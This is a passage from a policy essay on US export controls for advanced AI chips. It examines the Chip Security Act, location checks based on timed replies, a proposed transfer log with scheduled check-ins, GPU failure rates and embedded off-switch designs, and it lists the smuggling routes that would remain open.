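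Rehman, who has no legal experience, thinks the bill is too slow. The original version allowed 180 days for both of these steps. The committee's version also gives the department two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, if it decides to. If the Act became law in December 2026, basic mechanisms could come as late as December 2027 and stronger ones as late as December 2030, though the department could move faster. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, which would give owners time to prepare.

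Another clause comes close to creating a chip registry by letting the Commerce Department record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman regrets that this is optional, with good reason. Without such a record, BIS might have no independent list in which to look up a chip reported to have failed its check.

The Act's supporters have tried to reassure companies that it would not let anyone disable their chips. *The Chip Security Act*, a reply to critics from CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group linked to the Center for AI Safety, quotes a clause under which the Act may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (A kill switch lets somebody turn a chip off remotely, and geofencing stops it from working outside a permitted area.) The group overstates this clause by calling it an explicit ban. Under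 the quoted wording, the Act would not require Nvidia to build a kill switch, but the clause does not forbid Nvidia to build one.

The Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of it (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). In November, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills being considered for inclusion.

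On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved attaching three export-control bills to the defence package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that Scott's was the last approval needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, says this was the first time Scott had signalled support for the measures. The most prominent, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. On 4 December, negotiators were expected to release the package's text within days. The Chip Security Act was not yet law on 5 December, and its final wording could still differ from the committee's.

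### The dispute over the Act

The chip industry's main objection is that the technology is not ready. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the Act, has since said that when technical safeguards came up in private, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Foster added that they never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's questions about it.

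Foster has an interest in the Act, so this is weak evidence by itself. The H100 prototype and Nvidia's own development work are better evidence that timed replies are possible. "Untested" is a fairer description, since nobody has run such a system across hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners might want to defeat it. If pings proved infeasible, the Act would still allow audits, so the objection is stronger against a strict Commerce Department rule than against the Act. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* supports the Act partly because of this flexibility. CSET would also start with a choice of methods and let BIS narrow the options after testing.

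Another objection is that a location means little without context. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster whose controller has ties to China. The objection is correct, and better timing would not resolve it, because the hospital group and the company in Beijing from the earlier rental example would produce identical replies. A passed check is therefore not good evidence of lawful use. The objection is weaker against the Act, which is meant to detect chips that have left their authorised destination, and for that purpose the country is often what BIS needs to know.

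Critics also fear that location verification would hurt foreign sales. A data centre operator in Malaysia or Brazil might hesitate to buy hardware that regularly reports to American servers. Nvidia has campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports that China's internet regulator questioned the company in the summer of 2025 over claims that its H20 chips contained location tracking and could be shut down remotely.

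The CAIS Action Fund expects the opposite effect on trade. It argues that without a way to check locations, BIS must either restrict exports broadly, which drives buyers towards Chinese chips, or approve more exports and accept more smuggling. It also says that ping-based checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. A ping does reveal little, since it gives the landmark only an identity and a maximum distance, and none of the owner's data. IAPS describes the method as a way for owners to make verifiable claims about their chips, and rules out invasive, unilateral monitoring. However, the claims would hardly be voluntary if owners had to make them to buy the chips.

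The concern about kill switches has some basis in what proponents of location verification have written. IAPS suggests that regulators could one day use "region locking" to disable or slow down a chip whose location they cannot verify, and compares this with printer cartridges that work only in one part of the world. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and block a chip from connecting until someone had verified it.

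## Combining the checks so that a missing chip leaves a trace

A landmark can measure how long a chip takes to reply, but if no reply comes, somebody has to notice and ask why. Avellar and Grunewald recommend layering several methods: continuous timed replies, occasional video checks, and on-site inspections for risky exports or when something looks wrong. A transfer log could connect these layers by recording which chips should reply and when. The design below, which nobody has built, combines such a log with proposals from several sources.

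### The design

The log starts at production, when the fab commits to a list of electronic chip IDs for each batch, as nacicankaya proposes for TSMC. The fab also publishes how many IDs the list contains. The packager must then account for every ID with either an entry for a finished accelerator and its public key or a report that the chip failed.

After that, the seller and the buyer both sign each transfer. By signing, the buyer takes responsibility for the chip's check-ins. These are scheduled attestations, which in this design include a timed reply. The buyer has four weeks from shipment to install the chip, register its address and complete the first check-in. Nobody can see the chip while it is in a crate, but the deadline limits how long it can stay there before somebody asks about it.

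Once a week, a landmark challenges each chip, and the log stores the signed reply and the landmark's measurement. The landmark must choose a random nonce for each challenge, because a chip could sign a public value, such as the log's latest root, before the landmark started the clock. The signed reply can also include that root, which helps to date it. Landmarks run by different operators should take turns, because an attacker who controls a landmark can make up its timings, as Avellar and Grunewald warn.

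If a chip has not given a valid reply after three days of retries, the log's operator records a missed check-in. The holder then has two weeks to explain it with verifiable evidence. If the chip has failed, the holder sends it back to the manufacturer. If the holder has sold it, the buyer must sign for it. If it is in storage, the holder must show it during a visit or return it on request. If the holder gives no good explanation, BIS orders an inspection. Meanwhile, the chip stays on the check-in schedule, and the operator adds another entry for every week it misses.

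### Why a missed check-in needs its own entry

Detecting that a chip is missing requires a list of chips and a set time when each must be accounted for. An ordinary transfer log lists the chips but doesn't schedule any checks, so a year without entries for a chip looks the same whether the owner kept it or sold it without recording the sale.

With a schedule, every chip in the log should produce a new entry each week. Suppose someone takes chip 4,117 out of the data centre in week 20:

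```
Week 19   chip 4117   valid reply in 4 ms
Week 20   chip 4117   no valid reply; explanation due in week 22
Week 21   chip 4117   no valid reply
Week 22   chip 4117   no valid reply; no explanation; inspection ordered
```

These entries appear even if the company that lost the chip reports nothing. A corrupt operator could leave them out, but any reader who knew the schedule would then find a week with neither a reply nor a missed check-in. The operator could not forge a reply to fill the gap, because it does not have the chip's key.

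The design gets around the two-worlds argument for chips that are in the log because some of the log's contents now come from the chips themselves. If 500 chips have left the data centre, the log will differ from the one that would exist had they stayed.

A missed check-in alone is weak evidence of theft, but it starts an inquiry with a deadline. BIS and the data centres should agree in advance on what counts as an explanation and what happens if there is none. Otherwise, owners could blame every missed check-in on a malfunction, or officials could assume smuggling whenever a chip fails to report.

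### The 10,100 chips, week by week

In the running example, the factory makes 10,100 chips and leaves 100 of them out of the log. Suppose about one logged chip a week fails permanently and the data centre replaces it with a logged spare before the next check-in, so 10,000 chips are always due to check in.

| Week | What happens | Check-ins due | Valid replies | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The factory makes 10,100 chips and lists 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
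| 5 | The data centre has installed the 10,000 listed chips | 10,000 | 9,999 | 1 |
| 6–19 | Normal operation | 10,000 a week | About 9,999 a week | About 1 a week |
| 20 | Someone removes 500 chips | 10,000 | 9,499 | 501 |
| 21 | The 500 chips are still silent | 10,000 | 9,499 | 501 |
| 22 | The deadline for an explanation passes | 10,000 | 9,499 | 501 |

If the new holder runs the 500 chips in Shanghai and forwards the challenges there, the replies will miss the landmark's 12 ms limit. These check-ins also fail, but the log would show 500 slow replies instead of no replies.

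BIS could take 23 days to order an inspection after a chip leaves. If the chip leaves the day after its weekly check-in, the next one isn't due for six days, followed by three days of further attempts and two weeks for an explanation. Daily check-ins would save most of the first week. A sensible rule would also drop the two-week wait when hundreds of chips at one site stop checking in together. Even then, BIS would have only an early, dated lead on chips that were already gone.

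The other 100 chips are never due for a check-in because the schedule comes from the production list, and they are not on it. No landmark challenges them, so no reply is ever missing. While inspectors search for the 500 in week 22, these 100 could be training a model in a building BIS doesn't know about.

The design makes this omission harder. If the fab listed all 10,100 IDs and the packager hid 100 accelerators, the log would contain 100 IDs with neither a finished chip nor a report of failure. The packager would have to explain them, just as a data centre has to explain a missed check-in. To keep the 100 chips secret, somebody would have to leave them off the fab's list too.

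### How often chips go silent by accident

The assumption of about one failure a week comes from the study behind Avellar and Grunewald's replacement rate of 0.45 per cent a year. Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025), in *Story of Two GPUs*, examined 1,056 GPUs in Delta, a computing system at the University of Illinois. Staff replaced four of its 448 A100s in 895 days because they would not start, and two of its 608 H100s in 146 days because of memory faults. This gives:

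```
GPU-years = (448 × 895 + 608 × 146) / 365 = 1,342

rate      = 6 / 1,342 = 0.45% a year
```

In a data centre with 10,000 chips, that is about 45 a year. But the rate is based on only six replacements. If failures are random, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.97 per cent, or 16 to 97 chips a year.

Even a data centre that lost 97 chips a year would lose only about two a week, so ordinary wear cannot explain losing 500 in one week. A flood or a cooling failure could disable that many at once, but an inspector would still find the chips in the building.

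A slow theft is much harder to detect. Suppose an employee takes one working chip a week and reports it as failed. With the 45 real failures, the data centre would report 97 a year, which is still within the Delta study's range. At this pace it would take almost ten years to steal 500 chips from one site, but a smuggling ring with people in 100 data centres could collect 5,200 a year.

Check-ins from many sites would eventually give BIS a much better estimate of the normal failure rate. If BIS knew it was 45 a year, 97 failures would be obviously too many, because an honest data centre would report more than 61 only about once a century. A thief who took ten chips a year would still go unnoticed. The requirement to return failed chips is better protection because it doesn't depend on statistics, provided the manufacturer tests what it receives.

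New data centres need more tolerance for reported failures. During Delta's initial testing, serious errors were almost ten times as frequent as in normal operation, and the count of six replacements excludes that period. A smuggler could exploit this tolerance by stealing chips soon after delivery, when many failures are least surprising.

The design allows three days of further attempts because most faults are short. Cui and colleagues estimate that Delta's H100 servers were unavailable about 0.7 per cent of the time, which would mean about 70 of every 10,000 chips at any moment. The average repair took 2.2 hours, but one memory error put a server out of use for 19 hours. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, mentions maintenance and restarts that took up to 48 hours. It also explains that staff restart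 the whole server when one GPU needs a reset, so one faulty chip can make the others in its server miss a check-in too.

With one attempt per week, the log would therefore gain around 70 missed check-ins a week, nearly all of them harmless. Larger operators have the same problem. In their talk *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, Nvidia engineers Hoffman and Smith (2026) warn that with more than 10,000 GPUs, even a failure rate of 0.01 per cent means failures every day.

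### What Nvidia has begun to require

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its previously optional monitoring service. These customers will use it to verify the identity and location of their GPUs for BIS audits, and Nvidia will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

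This is the closest existing practice to scheduled check-ins, but it is still small. Nvidia said the service covered more than 100,000 GPUs, while Megaspeed alone had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by Bloomberg's count. Nvidia's description of the requirement also includes no schedule for the checks and no consequence for a GPU that stops responding. Without those two rules, a customer could switch off some of its GPUs without missing a check-in that BIS could ask about.

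Companies may accept such checks if they get something in return. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Nvidia partner with a regional hub in Malaysia, complained that honest customers there already face "an entirely new layer of compliance" under the November rule (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). But he also told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped it get approval. BIS could use this incentive by making check-ins a condition of the licences that many sales to Malaysia now need.

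### Chips that need permission to run

However fast the alarm, a stolen chip still works for whoever has it. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes chips that run only with a current authorisation. Thousands of small circuits called security blocks would sit among the ordinary ones. Each block would do a simple job that the chip needs, such as sending data in the right direction, and would stop doing it without permission:

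1. When the chip is switched on, each block starts with a usage allowance of zero, so the chip cannot do any useful work.
2. Each block generates a random nonce, which the chip's owner sends to an authoriser.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that nonce and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and increases its allowance.
5. Every operation reduces the allowance. At zero, the block stops working until it receives another licence.

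In what Petrie calls a "deadman's switch", the authoriser stops a chip by not renewing its licence, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded building.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. Unlike attestation, the main design stores no secret key in the chip for an attacker to extract. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them, which could mean thousands of precise edits with an ion beam on every chip. Petrie aims to stop a secret, well-funded project from unlocking more than 10,000 chips, which is a less ambitious goal than resisting a government that has physical possession of them.

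Chrome rejects certificates that lack proof of logging, and the authoriser could similarly refuse to license any chip without a log entry. The 100 unlogged chips in the example would then be nearly worthless to a buyer. The 500 stolen chips would lose their allowance when unplugged and would need new licences once they reached Shanghai.

For this to work, the authoriser has to know which chip it is licensing. A random nonce doesn't identify the chip, so an owner could switch off a logged chip and obtain a licence in its name for an unlogged one. One of Petrie's alternative designs would prevent this by building each nonce from the block's permanent ID and a counter, so that a licence for one chip's blocks would not work on another chip. But no version of the nonce shows where the chip is, so someone in Johor could request licences for chips in Shanghai. The authoriser would therefore also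 have to require a recent timed check-in.

### What authorisation would cost

A data centre that depends on licences has a new way to fail. After a power cut, all 10,000 chips would restart with no allowance, and none could work until the authoriser replied. Ordinary faults could add more licence requests. On Delta, an H100 server had a critical error every 292 hours on average. At that rate, 1,250 servers would need new licences about 100 times a day if every critical error forced a restart that cleared the allowance. That assumption makes the estimate deliberately high.

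Because the network can also fail, Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices for emergencies. Unplugging a chip clears its allowance, which limits how much longer licences would help a thief. Operators of data centres with no outside connection would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces, and might worry that the random-looking data contained something else. A design flaw in the blocks could stop legitimate customers from using their chips. Petrie expects normal chip-testing methods to limit this risk, but the manufacturer could not repair a flawed circuit with a software update after the sale.

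The signing keys are an even greater concern. Anyone who stole them could issue unlimited licences, and existing chips could not switch to new keys because the matching public keys are built into their circuits. Destroying every copy of the signing keys would permanently disable the chips. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches, and requiring several parties to sign together, but does not say who those parties should be. If any two of BIS, the Malaysian trade ministry and an independent body could issue a licence together, a single stolen key would not be enough to run a chip, and no single government could disable a chip by refusing to sign.

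Nvidia's slogan against backdoors, kill switches and spyware applies almost explicitly to a chip with an embedded off-switch. The company has also argued, in a sentence that the CAIS Action Fund quotes, that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors." That argument does not cover an embedded off-switch, which is hardware that the user does not control.

Critics of the Chip Security Act compare even location checks to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read messages. The government abandoned it after a backlash. The CAIS Action Fund replies that timed checks need no new hardware, cannot read customers' data and leave companies in control. Only the defence about data could apply to Petrie's design. The group, a leading supporter of location checks, also says it does not want kill switches in chips, so it is unlikely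 to campaign for them.

These objections are much stronger against an off-switch than against check-ins. An error at a landmark means somebody has to investigate a chip that never moved, while an error at an authoriser may stop a hospital's computers. A government that buys American chips could reasonably refuse to give Washington that power, even if it trusts the present administration.

Embedded off-switches would also not affect chips already sold, including those smuggled into China, because nobody can add circuits to finished silicon. Petrie notes that new hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and that replacing old accelerators with new ones takes even longer. An earlier proposal by Petrie would put an off-switch in firmware, using security hardware that chips already have. This would be quicker to introduce but easier to defeat with a physical attack, and a smuggler who already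 has working H100s has no reason to install the update.

### Which failures remain open

Remote use passes every check in the design, because the chips stay in their racks and reply on time no matter who rents them. An authoriser would keep renewing the chips' licences unless it learned about a new customer some other way. Petrie suggests that future licences could permit only certain models or approved workloads, but the authoriser would then have to know far more about what customers do with the chips.

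A front company could also pass these checks. If it signs for the chips, installs them at the registered address and completes every check-in, the log will contain nothing suspicious, even if the company's real owner could never have obtained a licence. More frequent check-ins would not expose the company, but an investigation of its ownership and finances might.

| Failure | What could expose it | Still open? |
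|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded at birth | Separate counts of chips, memory or certificates; a chip that turns up without an entry | Yes, because no check-in is ever due. Licences could help with future chips |
| Unrecorded transfer | A missed or slow check-in | Yes, if the chip changes hands without moving |
| False entry | The buyer's refusal to sign, an inspection, or a check-in that fails the distance limit | Yes, if the buyer is a front company |
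| Replica | A fresh challenge to the chip | Only if someone has copied or extracted the real chip's key, or can forward the challenge unnoticed |
| Relocated while running | A reply that takes too long | Yes, for short moves near a border and for copied keys |
| Powered off | A missed check-in, followed by a return request or a visit | Partly. The log shows that the chip is silent, but not where it is |
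| Remote use | An audit of contracts, payments and network records | Yes |
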